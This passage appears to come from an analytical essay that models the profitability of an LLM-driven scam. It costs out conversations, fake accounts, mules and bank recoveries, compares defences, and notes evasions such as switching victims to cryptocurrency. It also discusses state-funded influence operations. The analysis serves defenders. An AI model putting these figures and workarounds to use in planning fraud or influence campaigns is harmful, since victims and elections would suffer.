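These defences are easier to compare if they all act on the same scam. Suppose a scammer uses an LLM to talk to 10,000 people, at 20 cents per conversation, and 1% of them send him $200 each. He uses 100 fake accounts, bought at the American price of 26 cents each, and each lasts for 100 conversations. Banks stop or recover 16% of the payments, the share of eligible losses that British banks recovered. Each time, they also close the bank account that received the money, and he pays $300 to replace it. His money mules keep 10% of whatever gets through. All these figures are invented except the 26 cents, the 16% and the mules' commission.

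| | Amount |
|---|---|
| 100 payments of $200 | $20,000 |
| Payments that banks stop or recover | −$3,200 |
| Mules' commission | −$1,680 |
| 16 replacement accounts for receiving money | −$4,800 |
| 10,000 conversations | −$2,000 |
| 100 fake accounts for talking to people | −$26 |
| Profit | $8,294 |

Now change one thing at a time.

| Change | New profit | What it would take to end the profit |
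|---|---|---|
| A six-minute puzzle for each of 20 messages per conversation | $7,493 | Conversations at $1.03 instead of $0.20 |
| Fake accounts at the Japanese price | $7,827 | Fake accounts at $83 instead of $0.26 |
| Banks stop a third of payments instead of 16% | −$26 | This change is enough |

Postage and Japanese prices for fake accounts each reduce the scammer's profit by less than a tenth, while doubling the share of payments that banks stop ends it. Each extra stopped payment costs him the $180 he would have kept and the $300 bank account, or $480 in total. If banks stopped payments but left those accounts open, they would have to stop 89% of payments to end the profit. At the Japanese price, platforms could also end it by closing each fake account after about six conversations.

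If conversations became more expensive, the scammer could talk only to the most promising people. In the earlier example based on Herley's model, a scammer who did this still made about $3,500 when each conversation cost $20, so a cost of $1.03 would probably not stop him. Choosing victims carefully helps less against a bank that stops payments, but he can tell them to pay in cryptocurrency instead. If half of them gave up at that point and the other half managed it, with no mules and no blocked payments, he would make $7,974, almost as much as he did originally. The scam can therefore stay profitable even if a bank ends the profit from bank transfers.

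The answer also depends on the scam. The pharmacy spammers sent 12.4 million emails for each sale, so even a tiny charge per email would have made their spam unprofitable if they hadn't been able to steal computing power. A defence is strongest when it targets something the scammer already spends a lot on or can't easily replace. When an LLM runs the scam, the conversation is no longer expensive or hard to replace.

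### Operations that don't need a profit

None of these break-even points applies to a government-funded influence operation, which doesn't collect payments from victims or need to make a profit. A higher price only reduces what it can buy. $10,000 would buy about 38,000 phone codes at the American price or about 2,000 at the Japanese price. Two thousand accounts are still plenty for a campaign, and the Cambridge researchers note that state operators often have their own infrastructure and so may not pay the market price.

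Firms that sell influence are more exposed to payment blocking because they need paying clients. But those clients pay willingly and won't ask the bank for a refund, and an invoice for manipulating an election can look just like one for marketing. A platform can do more damage by closing the few accounts that have built up a real following, because neither a firm nor a government can replace them with a 26-cent verification code.
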